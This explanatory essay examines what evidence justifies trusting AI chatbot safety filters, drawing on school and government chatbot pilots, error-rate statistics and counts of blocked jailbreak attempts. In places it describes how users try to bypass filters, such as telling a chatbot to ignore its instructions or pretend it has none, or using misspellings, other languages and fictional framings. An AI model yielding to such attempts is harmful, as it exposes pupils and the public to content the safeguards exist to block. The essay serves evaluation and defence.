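# What evidence justifies public reliance on an AI system's safety filters

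## What safety filters do and what relying on them means

A safety filter, which developers also call a guardrail, is software that checks what a person types into an AI chatbot, or the chatbot's reply before it is sent, and blocks text that it classes as harmful or out of bounds. Public agencies have begun to place these filters between citizens and large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT. The education departments of South Australia and New South Wales each run a chatbot for school pupils (EdChat and NSWEduChat), and the British government has built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions about public services. Someone has to decide that the filters are good enough before a wide release, and in all three cases that decision followed a pilot, a limited release to real users. Whether a pilot or any other test can support the decision depends on what the filters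 do, how they fail, and what people mean by calling them safe.

### The path of a message

Suppose a Year 10 pupil writing a history essay asks the school chatbot how the Nazi extermination camps operated. An input filter checks the question before it reaches the model. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, uses the word "guardrail" only for components like this that are separate from the model, so an agency can test or replace them on their own. The crudest input filter is a list of banned words. Most newer ones are classifiers, models that sort text into categories and respond to the meaning of a sentence as well as its words. EducationHQ, an Australian education news site, lists separate input checks in NSWEduChat for attempts to bypass the protections, profanity and inappropriate meaning. EdChat uses a Microsoft filtering service. According to Microsoft, when its filters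 find text above the chosen limit, they stop the request and the application receives an error that names the category.

A question that passes goes to the model together with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the agency. GOV.UK Chat's instructions, for example, tell the model to use only guidance published on GOV.UK. Instructions influence a model's answers but don't guarantee that it will comply. According to its design note *Output guardrails* (2024), the Government Digital Service decided to filter GOV.UK Chat's answers after red teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, exposed problems that its developers did not believe better instructions would solve.

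The model may also refuse a request itself, because its developer trained it to turn down certain requests. To the pupil, a refusal looks much like a block, but it can happen without triggering any filter. If staff alerts depend on the filter, staff may not be alerted to the request, and the only record of it may be a line in the log.

If the model does answer, an output filter checks the draft before the pupil sees it. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes a filter that makes a further call to a language model to check for personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, among other things. The filter is therefore the same kind of system as the model it checks, which is one reason why nobody can simply add up the protection that each layer offers.

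The remaining safeguards are the log and the alert. The NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat Parental Privacy Notice* tells families that the system records every question and response, that teachers may be able to review them, and that the filter may pass self-harm concerns to the school. The South Australia Department for Education's *EdChat* page describes a notification that goes to the principal by default. After hours, it may arrive on the following school day, and the department does not monitor use in real time. Willunga High School (2026) told parents in a letter that pupils would have access around the clock during the school year. A pupil who uses EdChat on a Friday night may therefore have only the automatic safeguards until Monday. Both the school and the department say EdChat is not meant for wellbeing support, but a distressed pupil can still turn to it.

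### Two errors and one threshold

A filter can let harmful content through (a miss, or false negative) or block acceptable content (a false alarm, or false positive). Many filters give each message a score, say from 0 to 1, and block it when the score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that score below the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable messages that score at or above it. Lowering the threshold can only add to the messages the filter blocks, so misses fall or stay level while false alarms rise or stay level.

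In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages from pupils, 20 are harmful. With the threshold at 0.7, the filter blocks 12 harmful messages and 5 harmless ones. At 0.4, it blocks 18 harmful messages and 60 harmless ones. The lower threshold reduces the number of missed harmful messages from 8 to 2, but it also blocks 55 more legitimate questions. Reducing both kinds of errors at once requires a better classifier.

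A single accuracy figure is a poor summary of how well a filter works. A filter that blocked nothing would be right about 980 of these 1,000 messages, an accuracy of 98%, but would miss every harmful one. GovTech nevertheless reasons that a filter with 95% accuracy in detecting a type of content sets a floor of 95% for the safety of the whole system.

Real thresholds also depend on how someone defines harm. Microsoft grades text on hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each as safe, low, medium or high. The filters block medium and high by default, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Under violence, the definition of medium includes historical references to the Holocaust without endorsement, so the default setting could block the Year 10 essay question. The question could also pass, because the definition of safe overlaps with medium and includes terms related to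 violence in history and education. Under self-harm, the example for low is a person who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default setting lets that message through to the model.

Whether this second outcome counts as a miss depends on what the school wants from its filter. Answering a plea for help with an error message is unkind, but a school that learns of such messages only when the filter flags them will not learn of this one. Here a single threshold determines both what the pupil may see and what staff should know. An agency can separate these decisions. GovTech suggests logging text with a low score, warning the user at a middle score and blocking only at a high score. Microsoft offers a mode that labels content without blocking it, although customers need approval to use it for these four categories.

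The names of the filter settings can mislead. Microsoft's guide to guardrails describes the "low" threshold as the least restrictive, while its configuration guide calls the same setting, which blocks low, medium and high content, the strictest. The configuration guide is correct, because this setting blocks the most content. An official who reports that the filters are "set to high" may therefore mean either the most or the least restrictive setting.

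### Ordinary and adversarial use

A safety filter's error rates are measured on a particular set of messages and may not hold for others. In ordinary use, people write for their own purposes, such as getting a summary of a novel, and the filter doesn't influence what they type. In adversarial use, the sender chooses messages to get past the filter and tries something else after a block. Robustness is how well safeguards hold under adversarial use.

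A filter's chance of missing a single harmful message can be much lower than the chance that a persistent sender gets one through. Suppose the filter misses 1 harmful message in 100. Someone who sends one such message has a 1% chance of getting it through. A pupil who makes five attempts has about a 5% chance of getting at least one through, and a person who makes a hundred has about a 63% chance (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 100). This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. A sender who learns from each block will have a better chance than this, and one who repeats a failed idea will have a worse one. Pupils also talk to each other, so a wording that works may soon spread through a whole year group.

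Microsoft's *EdChat* (2024), a customer story about the South Australian pilot, treats pupils' freedom to write their own prompts as a practical evaluation of the safeguards. But being free to probe a filter is not the same as trying to defeat it, and the pilot's participants had come to use a study tool.

### Five things that "safe" can mean

An agency that says its filters are safe may be making any of five claims. England's Department for Education (2026) asks suppliers for something close to four of them in its product safety standards, *Generative AI*.

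The mildest claim is that users rarely encounter harmful content in normal use. For example, a Year 8 class might use the chatbot for a term to make quizzes and tidy up paragraphs without anyone receiving violent or sexual text they did not ask for. The English standards go further and require products to prevent access to harmful content "effectively and reliably".

Curious users test the filters harder. A fourteen-year-old might ask for insults about a classmate, get a refusal, then ask for a "story" with the classmate in it, misspell the rude words and switch to another language before giving up after ten minutes. A claim that the safeguards stop users like him covers much of what teenagers do. The Department for Education therefore wants filtering to handle misspellings, abbreviations and several languages, and to work throughout a conversation. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers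 for these categories on eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others, which matters in any school where pupils speak Arabic or Vietnamese at home.

A determined attacker might be an older pupil who copies a bypass method from an online forum and spends a weekend trying to extract degrading sexual text about a girl in his class. The standards call for robust protection against such "jailbreaking". The claim that safeguards stop or slow him is the most demanding one about harmful content. Slowing him helps if an alert reaches an adult who acts on it in time, but notifications may wait until the next school day, leaving him the weekend to keep trying.

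Legitimate questions should also get through, including those for the essay on the camps and a health class's questions about contraception. England's statutory safeguarding guidance, which *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools 2026* (2026) quotes, warns that "over blocking" must not lead to unreasonable restrictions on what schools can teach. This claim is in tension with the other three, since a filter that blocked every message would satisfy them but be useless. The Government Digital Service, in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), describes balancing safety with natural conversation as a continuing tension in its design work.

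Finally, all this may have to stay true after launch. Over the summer the department switches to a newer model, and in the first week of term pupils use slang for extreme dieting that is new to the filter. The spring results came from testing the old model, when people wrote slightly differently. The English standards therefore call for tests of each new version before release and for filters that keep up with new kinds of harmful content.

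Evidence for one claim does not establish another. A term without complaints from Year 8 is weak evidence that the filter will work against the pupil with the forum post. A filter that resists bypass attempts may still fail in ordinary use, since a model can give a dangerous answer to a question about losing weight without anyone trying to elicit one.

### What it means to rely on a filter

Relying on a filter means acting on a claim about it without personally checking each case. A teacher who sets chatbot homework for 28 pupils relies on the filter because she will not read 28 conversations as they happen. She depends on her principal, the principal on the department, and the department on a supplier. Each of them needs a reason to trust the person or organization they depend on, and that reason has to come from evidence somebody gathered beforehand.

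An adult who tries a chatbot at home needs less evidence that its safety filters work. He sees his own conversation, can leave at any moment, and mostly bears the consequences himself. A public agency decides for other people, and in schools those people are children, who are less able to recognise a harmful answer and less free to leave. Parents at Willunga High School can withdraw a child from EdChat at any time, but the child may then do a different activity from the rest of the class. In New South Wales use is optional, though the department treats the consent that parents gave at enrolment as covering it. Parents can choose well only if they know how the system performs. The Willunga letter invites an informed decision and mentions the content filter, but it doesn't include a figure for how often the filter fails.

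Accountability is another reason to seek evidence. The National AI in Schools Taskforce's *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*, which Australia's education ministers published in 2023, expects schools to use tools that have been tested beforehand and to monitor their effects. It leaves teachers and school leaders accountable for decisions they make with the tools' support. Few principals could test a filter themselves, so in practice the department must obtain the evidence.

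English law offers a parallel in a challenge by Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, to South Wales Police's pilot of live facial recognition. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sexual bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The judges found that understandable, but held that the police still had to meet the duty because they could not delegate it. They thought it was, if anything, more important to gather the relevant information before or during a trial. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) notes that there was no clear evidence of actual bias, and the force lost on this point because it had not made reasonable enquiries.

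The judgment concerns equality law and does not bind an Australian school system, and a content filter is much less intrusive than a police camera. But the judgment's reasoning fits the present problem fairly closely, because an agency that has seen no harm in a pilot and has a supplier's assurance is in much the same position as the police force was. In England the judgment may be directly relevant, since the Department for Education presents its testing standards as a way to help schools meet the same equality duty.

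There is a reasonable case against setting the bar too high. Pupils who have no school chatbot will use a public one, probably with weaker controls and no alert to anybody. The Government Digital Service also concedes that no application of this kind is completely foolproof, so an agency that waited for certainty would never offer one. But to decide how much risk to accept, an agency must still know roughly how often its own filters fail, and for whom, so that it can compare a school chatbot with the alternative.

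Public statements seldom make that possible. In *Student use of NSWEduChat*, the NSW Department of Education describes the chatbot's student mode as "rigorously tested" in 50 trial schools. Yet on its *NSWEduChat* page, the department says the initial trial aimed to understand the effects of generative AI on teaching and learning. The trial may well have taught the department something about safety too, but readers can't tell from the word "tested" which of the five claims the schools tested, or how. Usage logs, counts of failed attacks, labelled test sets, red teaming, tests of the layers together and monitoring after launch each produce a different kind of evidence, and anyone deciding on a release has to work out which kind is relevant to which claim.

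## What usage figures from a pilot record

Usage logs are usually the first evidence an agency has about its chatbot, because they accumulate without anyone designing a test. EdChat stores every prompt and response, and the department can sort them by the sender's school, year level and gender. Someone must decide whom to count, over what period and under which headings before these records can become a published figure. South Australia has published much of how it produced its figures, so outsiders can trace them from the log to the press release, where they appear next to claims about safety.

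### The first trial

The Premier of South Australia (2023) announced in July of that year that the first EdChat trial would run for eight weeks at eight schools. According to The Conversation's *High school students are using a ChatGPT-style app in an Australia-first trial*, the trial would explore how AI could support learning, as well as its benefits and risks. The government would then decide whether to adopt the tool in other schools.

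Microsoft's *Learning in the AI era*, published after the trial ended in August, reports that more than 1,500 students and 150 educators took part. The department chose the schools for their digital maturity, and each principal controlled how many people used EdChat and how. The article says about 20% of the students were active at the start of the trial and describes a surge towards the end. Microsoft's customer story of April 2024 applies the same 20% to "the trial phase" and doesn't date the increase. If the customer story is right, most of what the trial revealed about the filters came from around 300 pupils. If the first article is right, the number was higher by August, but Microsoft doesn't give it. Neither account defines "active" or reports how many messages the pupils sent. Dailey (2025), in *Case Study*, gives a different size for the trial, 2,000 students.

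The customer story reports that the trial "solidified" the department's confidence in EdChat's architecture and in the effectiveness of its safety measures. Microsoft sells the filtering service, so it is describing its own product, but the department shares the judgement. Both Microsoft articles quote the department's chief information officer, Daniel Hughes: "We now know that EdChat was safe and appropriate for school use". Education Today printed nearly the same text as Microsoft's 2023 article, so its version is closer to a reprint than an independent check. None of these accounts gives the number of messages the filters blocked or the number of harmful ones that got through, and none mentions anyone reading the conversations to find out.

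A department can learn a little about a system's architecture from eight weeks of use. If pupils could log in and the service coped with a whole class typing at once, the department learned that the parts work together on a normal day. It learned what happens when the filtering service stops responding only if that happened during the trial and somebody noticed.

### From the log to the headline

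In 2024, the department worked with Quantium Telstra, a data analytics company, and The Learning Future, an education consultancy, on a larger review of EdChat's first full year. It published their Insights Report on 15 September 2025, the day it announced the tool's release to all public secondary students. The announcement, South Australia Department for Education's *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools* (2025), reports that 41% of students and 36% of educators used the tool at least once in the year, and that 93% of student prompts in school hours related to curriculum subjects.

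The review's appendix describes how the analysts calculated such figures. They used data from the 16 pilot schools from July 2023 to June 2024 and removed 1,936 user profiles that belonged to corporate staff and others outside the pilot, which left 9,766 students and 1,414 educators. To calculate the share who used EdChat, they needed to know how many people had access on a given day. The South Australia Department for Education had no reliable record of this, so the analysts assumed that each year level at each school gained access around the date of its first message.

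The analysts warned that this estimate might make the rates too low, for example if only one Year 9 class had access but they counted all of Year 9. The estimate could also make the rates too high, because a year level that had access but never used it would have no first message and might be left out of the count.

An "active user" in the review is anyone who sent EdChat at least one query during the year. A student who typed "hello" in one lesson counts the same as a student who used it every evening. Students also had access for very different lengths of time, with some year levels starting in July 2023 and others in June 2024, the last month of the period. About 4,000 of the 9,766 students (41%) sent at least one query, and nearly 5,800 sent none.

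Willunga High School gave families a larger number. It said the department had developed EdChat by trialling it with more than 2,500 educators and 10,000 students, just above a list of features that includes the content filter. The South Australian Government's *AI to roll out across South Australian secondary schools* includes both students and staff in the 10,000. Dailey reports more than 10,000 students using EdChat "regularly". Westwell, in *AI in education*, a column he wrote as the department's chief executive, reports over 4,400 active students and mentions 17 schools, so he may be counting a longer period or a wider group. A parent could easily read the 10,000 as the number of pupils who had tried the filter, but by the review's count, fewer than half of the students had sent even one message.

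To find out what students used EdChat for, the analysts grouped messages into interactions. An interaction is one user's messages within a single session, with gaps of less than an hour between them. Students produced about 90,500 text interactions, or roughly 23 per active student. A language model summarised the prompts in each interaction in a short paragraph, then assigned the paragraph to one of 18 school subjects or to "not curriculum related". English had the largest share, at 22.66%, followed by science at 20.29%. Another 5,788 interactions, or 6.39%, were classed as not curriculum related. The department's figure of 94% for curriculum-related interactions is 100% minus that share, rounded.

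The analysts checked the sorting by labelling 100 student interactions by hand and comparing the model's labels with their own. They also ran the model ten times on a small sample to see whether its answers were stable, and looked at about 500 interactions from the full set. They accepted lower accuracy because pupils often don't name the subject they are asking about, and they call the resulting statistics "indicative only".

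This is good enough to show that pupils use EdChat far more for English than for dance. But the 94% doesn't measure safety, because a message can belong to a school subject and still be harmful. The keywords for health and physical education include mental health, drugs and alcohol, and sexual health, so a girl's description of her own panic attacks could fall in the same category as a boy's question about the muscles of the leg. A question about making explosives could count as science. The 6.39% doesn't measure harm either, since much of it may be jokes and messages about football.

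The summarising step could hide more, because a short summary may leave out a single worrying message. If a pupil sends nineteen messages about photosynthesis and one about wanting to hurt a classmate, the whole interaction may be classified as science. The analysts also sorted prompts by topic, which is a different task from judging whether EdChat's answers were safe.

The appendix has no category for blocked, harmful or missed content. The analysts did not classify requests for images, although, according to the Willunga letter to parents, EdChat's design prevents deepfakes and inappropriate images. The appendix also lists the main report's 22 figures, whose titles cover uptake, remoteness, gender, subjects, teachers' tasks and the complexity of pupils' questions. None of the titles mentions filters, blocks or alerts. The report's text may still discuss filters, but the South Australia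 Department for Education describes the review as focused on "uptake and usage".

The review is careful about uptake and fairly open about its weaknesses, but problems arise when officials use its findings to answer a different question. A statement to the Parliament of South Australia (2025) cited positive engagement in the pilot and the tool's "strong technical efficacy" as reasons for the earlier release of EdChat to all staff. Engagement is a finding about usage, and while the claim of technical efficacy may rest on real tests, readers can't tell from the phrase what was measured.

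### From free use to effective filters

Microsoft treats pupils' free use of EdChat as a test of the system's safeguards. That argument holds only if free use exposed the filters to the kinds of messages they would receive after release, no serious failure became known, and any serious failure would have become known.

Pupils probably had a good deal of freedom, though less than the "free rein" in Microsoft's 2023 article suggests. The same article says principals had full control over how pupils used EdChat, and it praises the logging that lets staff see pupils' activity even at weekends. A fifteen-year-old who knows that a teacher can read his questions may keep the worst ones to himself or take them to a public chatbot. And if the 300 pupils spent eight weeks summarising chapters and asking for essay ideas, the violence filter may have had almost nothing to block.

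The trial probably did not test the filters under all the conditions of later use. The first eight schools were digitally mature, but Hughes wanted the next phases to reach remote and rural schools and poorer communities. Eight weeks is also a short time for pupils to find ways around a filter and share them. After the trial, the department planned to readjust the controls for different groups of pupils, so later pupils would use a slightly different system.

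A small pilot can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose that one pupil in 1,000 makes a serious attempt to extract degrading sexual text about a classmate. A trial with 300 active pupils has about a 74% chance of including no such pupil, but with 50,000 pupils the department should expect about 50. Even if the filter were useless against such attempts, the small trial would most likely look just as successful.

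The published accounts don't establish whether any serious failure became known during the trial. Hughes's statement implies that there was none, but Microsoft doesn't report who looked or what would have counted as serious. Pupils did find failures of another kind, because they had a reason to check EdChat's answers. Rosie Heinicke, the principal of Mitcham Girls High School, told Microsoft that students cross-checked the answers and occasionally found inaccuracies or improper sources.

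The weakest premise is that failures would have come to light.

Few people notice when a filter misses harmful text. The school isn't notified, because the filter wasn't triggered. The pupil who receives the text may have wanted it, and if he tells anyone, it will probably be his friends. A distressed pupil may not recognise that an answer is bad. A teacher may glance at a pupil's screen during a lesson, but can't do so at ten at night. The log should contain the misses, but someone has to search it to find them.

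A count of blocked messages doesn't show what share of harmful messages the filter misses. Suppose pupils send 900 harmful messages in a year and the filter blocks 810 of them, a miss rate of 10%. If they send 8,100 and the filter blocks 810, the miss rate is 90%. Staff see 810 blocks in both cases, because the count depends on how much harmful content pupils send as well as how much of it the filter catches. False alarms also add to the count, which makes it even harder to interpret.

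American figures show that such counts are at least practical to publish. Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* draws on data from 1,312 school districts that use the company's monitoring product. The system blocked or flagged at least one request under the district's policies in 241,519 conversations, or about 20%. In a breakdown of deflected student queries reported by Education Week (2026), 95% were attempts to get AI to do schoolwork, 2% concerned games and just under 1% concerned sexual content. A district that tightened its homework rules could therefore double its blocks without any change in how much harmful content its pupils requested. Neither set of figures includes a miss rate.

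The NSW Department of Education makes a shorter version of the argument from use. It says schools "rigorously tested" NSWEduChat's student mode, then reports that principals called it a valuable resource for independent learning, critical thinking and engagement. That feedback is about education, and the page gives no method or results for testing the filters. A trial in fifty schools is much larger than South Australia's, which began with eight, and would give a department many more chances to notice problems. But if nobody set out to record the filters' misses, most of the extra misses in a larger trial would go unrecorded.

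### What real use can reveal

The South Australian department has a serious reply. Westwell argues that the technology changes too fast for schools to wait for research to settle on good practice, and that a school system should learn from what its pupils do. He expects risks that will surprise the department. Adults who write test questions can include only the misbehaviour they think of, and teenagers will think of more. The American interviewee in Education Week's report likewise expects pupils to try to get around the guardrails.

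A study from Singapore supports the department on both points. Yeo's 2026 conference paper, *LLM Safety in an Educational Context*, examines logs from five weeks of real lessons in which pupils used a chatbot on the national learning platform. The project team used the logs and earlier research to draw up a preliminary list of risks, including violence, self-harm and cyberbullying. It then selected 120 conversations, favouring risky and less clear-cut ones, and asked 12 educators to decide which required a teacher to step in. Each educator explained their reasoning in a one-hour interview.

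Pupils probed the chatbot even in lessons taught by their own teachers. They repeatedly sent meaningless prompts, refused to do the task, and told the chatbot to complete it for them. Many used demeaning and intimidating language towards it. Some described painful events in their lives that fell short of self-harm but still needed an adult's attention, and the educators wanted a way to tell these from stories invented for mischief. The team added categories such as student distress, emotional overreliance and learning distractions, which it had not found in existing safety frameworks.

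No filter vendor's list of hate, sex, violence and self-harm would have led the team to all of these. But people found them by reading whole conversations with harm in mind, rather than by sorting summaries by school subject. The team picked the 120 conversations for their difficulty, so the sample can't show how often pupils behave this way. The paper also doesn't measure how many harmful messages a filter would miss.

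Real use is also a good source of evidence about false alarms, because a blocked pupil or teacher knows about the block and has a reason to complain. *What do schools and teachers think of AI in classrooms?*, by Kovanovic, de Laat and Marrone, draws on surveys of about 90 teachers and 700 students in the EdChat trial. It first appeared in The Conversation in September 2024 as *We nicknamed it Eddy*. It reports that teachers felt safer with EdChat than with ChatGPT because nobody trains models on the pupils' data. But the teachers also found that the filters sometimes interfered with learning about history, reproductive health and politics, and one history teacher complained that the "censorship was difficult to get around".

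The article doesn't give the number of teachers who had this problem, and a false alarm rate would require labelled examples. Still, the complaint concerns a sizeable part of what pupils do, since history, health and physical education, and civics together made up 18% of the text interactions in the department's review. The table of subjects doesn't show how many of those interactions were blocked, or how many pupils gave up on a topic after the first block. The department could find out by having history and health teachers read the blocked messages and mark those that a pupil had good reason to send.

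The same logs can help the department decide what to test and when to have staff available. If nearly 6,000 interactions in a year concern health, a test of the filters should include many ordinary health questions alongside the dangerous ones that resemble them. Westwell reports uptake of around 40% in both city and country schools but large differences between individual schools, so a department that samples conversations should not take them all from the schools with the highest uptake. He also notes that pupils kept using EdChat in the evenings and at weekends. The department could use the times of those messages to estimate how many alerts are likely to wait until the next school day, and for how long.

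## What can be inferred when no attack succeeded in a pilot

The accounts of the EdChat trial don't give the number of attempts to bypass its safeguards, which developers call jailbreaks. Britain's Government Digital Service reports that users of GOV.UK Chat made 508 such attempts over two pilots and that its safeguards prevented all of them. This is better evidence of robustness than a count of users, because these users were trying to make the system misbehave. But a weak filter can also block a few hundred attempts, so we need to know how high a failure rate this record can rule out.

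### Two pilots and 508 attempts

The Government Digital Service tested an early version of the chatbot with 1,000 invited users in 2023. Beforehand, colleagues from across government did their best to break it. They found some exploits, and the team built safeguards against them, according to the team's reply to a reader of *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024).

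The first of the two larger pilots opened in November 2024. It was for people who rely on GOV.UK to run a business, according to Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), and 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second pilot, in October 2025, 641 people used a test version of the GOV.UK app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions. These totals and the 508 attempts appear in Government Digital Service's blog post *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (16 March 2026).

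The post doesn't explain how the team counted attempts, how many people made them, or how many took place in each pilot. It defines a jailbreak attempt as an effort to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful response. The tool's official record, *GOV.UK Chat*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, uses a wider definition that covers any output outside the intended use. Getting the chatbot to write a limerick about VAT would count as a successful jailbreak under the record's definition, but perhaps not under the post's.

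A week before the post, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a parliamentary question about the chatbot's accuracy and safeguards. She said the system "successfully prevented all attempted efforts to circumvent its safeguards" during the October 2025 pilot (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That pilot was the smaller of the two, and if people attacked the system at the same rate as in the first, her statement covers only about 51 attempts.

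The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) had already announced in December that the government would release the chatbot on the basis of the pilots. The March post confirms the decision and presents the 508 prevented attempts as a reason for greater confidence in running public-facing language models at scale. The team also had evidence from accuracy scores, user surveys and red teaming by outside specialists.

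When the first pilot began, the Government Digital Service told the public in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that bypassing the system's safeguards "remains a possibility" and had already happened in internal testing. It argued that this should not worry ordinary users, because only people who force the system to misbehave are likely to see the results. It also argued that testing in the open helps the team find and fix weaknesses by showing how people behave outside the laboratory.

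According to an internal design note from July 2024, the Government Digital Service chose a quick version of the output filter to meet the deadline for a live pilot, and left its accuracy for later assessment. The team accepted that the filter might miss inappropriate messages because this was "acceptable in a closed pilot". That standard was sensible for an experiment with a limited group, but a general release needs a stricter one, and the results of the pilot have to show that the filter meets it.

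### An upper limit on the success rate

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Assume for the moment that p is the same for every attempt and that one attempt has no influence on another. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, 508 failures in a row would be very surprising. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit:

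p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 508 attempts the limit is 0.59%, or about one success in 170. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n for large n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

The true rate may be much lower than 0.59%, or even zero. We can't tell which from the pilots, and the difference matters more as use grows. Bypass attempts made up 1.9% of the 26,508 questions in the pilots. At that rate, one million questions would include about 19,000 attempts, of which about 113 would succeed at the 0.59% upper limit. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week the chatbot launched, so they would reach one million questions by asking fewer than two each on average.

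Whether 113 successful attacks would be tolerable depends on what they produce. GOV.UK Chat summarises guidance and makes no decisions about anyone, so many of them would cause only embarrassment. Few education departments would accept 113 pupils getting a school chatbot to write degrading sexual text about a classmate.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of success here too. At 0.59% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 45% chance of at least one success. For the claim made to Parliament, which involved about 51 attempts, the limit is about 5.7% per attempt.

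The two pilots probably tested different systems, which is another problem with adding them together. The July 2024 design note specifies OpenAI's GPT-4o for the output filter. By October 2025, according to the official record, the chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and a language model still did the filtering. Attempts that failed against the earlier filter are weaker evidence about the later one.

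### Many attempts from few people

The calculation so far treats the 508 attempts as independent, but a user who wants to trick a chatbot usually tries more than once. He might ask it to ignore its instructions, then ask again more politely, then tell it to pretend that it has none. If the first version fails, the others will probably fail for the same reason, so ten attempts by one person provide less information than one attempt each by ten people.

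Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of the same person's attempts. The correlation is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if a person's attempts always succeed or fail together. With ten attempts per person and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. Dividing 508 by 5.5 leaves the equivalent of about 92 independent attempts, which raises the upper limit from 0.59% to 3.2%. For a million questions, the upper limit rises from about 113 successes to about 610.

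Both inputs are invented, and the correction is only approximate because the correlation can't be estimated without any successes. The real limit could be lower if most attackers tried once, or higher if a few people made nearly all the attempts. The Government Digital Service could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many people made the 508 attempts and how many distinct methods they used.

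### Successes that nobody noticed

GOV.UK Chat has a component called JailbreakChecker, in which a language model reads each question and marks it pass or fail as a bypass attempt. No published account links the 508 attempts to this component. If the count came from JailbreakChecker, the finding that all of them failed would be nearly true by definition, because the component would count only the attempts it caught. The team may instead have included attempts that the output filter caught or that people found in the logs, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how the attempts were counted.

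An attack that no check detects looks like an ordinary exchange in the log, so it is missing from both the count of attempts and the count of successes.

Besides running automatic checks, the team had people score 1,084 questions and answers from the website and review the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app during the pilots. Both reviews were mainly about the quality of answers, and the second probably excluded the exchanges that would show a successful bypass, because it covered only questions within the chatbot's remit. A question that tricked the chatbot into explaining how to forge a document, for example, would be out of scope. The Government Digital Service also describes live monitoring that flags possible safety problems for human review, but this helps only when the monitoring detects the problem.

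Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged exchanges would fill this gap. Removing the 508 attempts from the 26,508 questions leaves 26,000 such exchanges. If reviewers drew 1,000 of these at random, read each one with the surrounding conversation and found no successful bypass, they could state with 95% confidence that the 26,000 contained at most about 76. Even 76 successes, added to the 508 failures, would mean that 13% of attempts had worked, more than twenty times the limit of 0.59%.

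Reading 5,000 exchanges without finding a success would lower the ceiling to about 14 successes, or 2.7% of attempts. At a minute per exchange, this would take about 83 hours. The team could reduce the work by running a different kind of detector over all 26,000 exchanges, reading everything it flagged, and randomly sampling the rest. The random sample would still be necessary because two detectors built on similar language models may miss the same successes.

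Reviewers can overlook things too, and they need a clear rule for what counts as a successful attack. Their time is also limited. According to the official record, questions and answers are stored for 12 months, so the logs from the October 2025 pilot reach that limit in October 2026.

### The people who try next

The pilot users, who were business users on a website and invited testers of an app, are not a random sample of the people who will attack a government chatbot. Some were presumably curious about what they could make it say, but a person who wants to embarrass the government or win an argument on a forum has more reason to persist and may know more about how such systems fail.

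An attacker's knowledge of a system affects the chance of success. Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) reports that the team's own jailbreak testing showed that access to the prompts, the written instructions to the model, would give an attacker a significant advantage. The team therefore decided to publish the program's logic and keep the prompts private. That protects the chatbot as long as the prompts stay private, but the pilot users presumably had no copy of them, so their failed attacks reveal little about what an attacker with a copy could do.

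More fundamentally, attackers choose their inputs. The rule of three works for a machine that fails at a steady rate, such as a bottling line that spills one bottle in a thousand. A safety filter may block a thousand wordings but let the next one through every time. Once someone finds and posts that wording, people who copy it could go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding overnight, even though the filter hasn't changed. Deliberate attacks therefore have no fixed p to estimate, and the 0.59% describes at most the attempts these users made.

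The chatbot has since become available to a wider public. It was released to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by the official launch more than 7,800 people had asked more than 15,000 questions, and that the chatbot had performed as well as in the recent pilot. The post describes the quiet period as a chance to make sure that the safety measures were working as planned, but it does not say how many attempts were made to bypass them.

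Later accounts don't give one either. In July, Cummings's *GOV.UK app* (2026) reported thousands of users and listed their favourite topics. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot experimental and dealt mainly with how it looks on a phone. The consumer group Which? tested the chatbot for *Government launches AI chatbot*, but with common tax questions.

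At the pilots' rate, the first 15,000 questions would have included nearly 290 bypass attempts. The results would be worth publishing whether or not any attempt succeeded. If all of them failed, and the other assumptions held, the upper limit would fall from 0.59% to about 0.38%. If one succeeded, the public would learn how the team discovered it and how quickly it repaired the fault, which would be more useful to know.

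### Ordinary use

The assumptions are easier to accept when people use a chatbot as intended, since thousands of pupils asking similar questions about photosynthesis come much closer to repeated trials. Students had about 90,500 text interactions with EdChat, according to its review. If someone had checked every one and found no harmful answer, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about 0.0033%, or one interaction in 30,000. That would be strong evidence that pupils rarely meet harmful content in normal use.

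Nobody reports having done this. If the analysts had checked the roughly 500 interactions they looked at for harm and found none, they could have set an upper limit of 0.6% on the rate of harm. That limit depends on how many interactions someone checks, so the other 90,000 would not lower it.

Clustering also applies here, because each active student contributed about 23 interactions. If outcomes from the same student had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.2 and the limit for a full check would rise to about 0.011%. Even so, a department that read a few thousand randomly chosen conversations could make a solid claim about ordinary use.

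### How long a clean record must be

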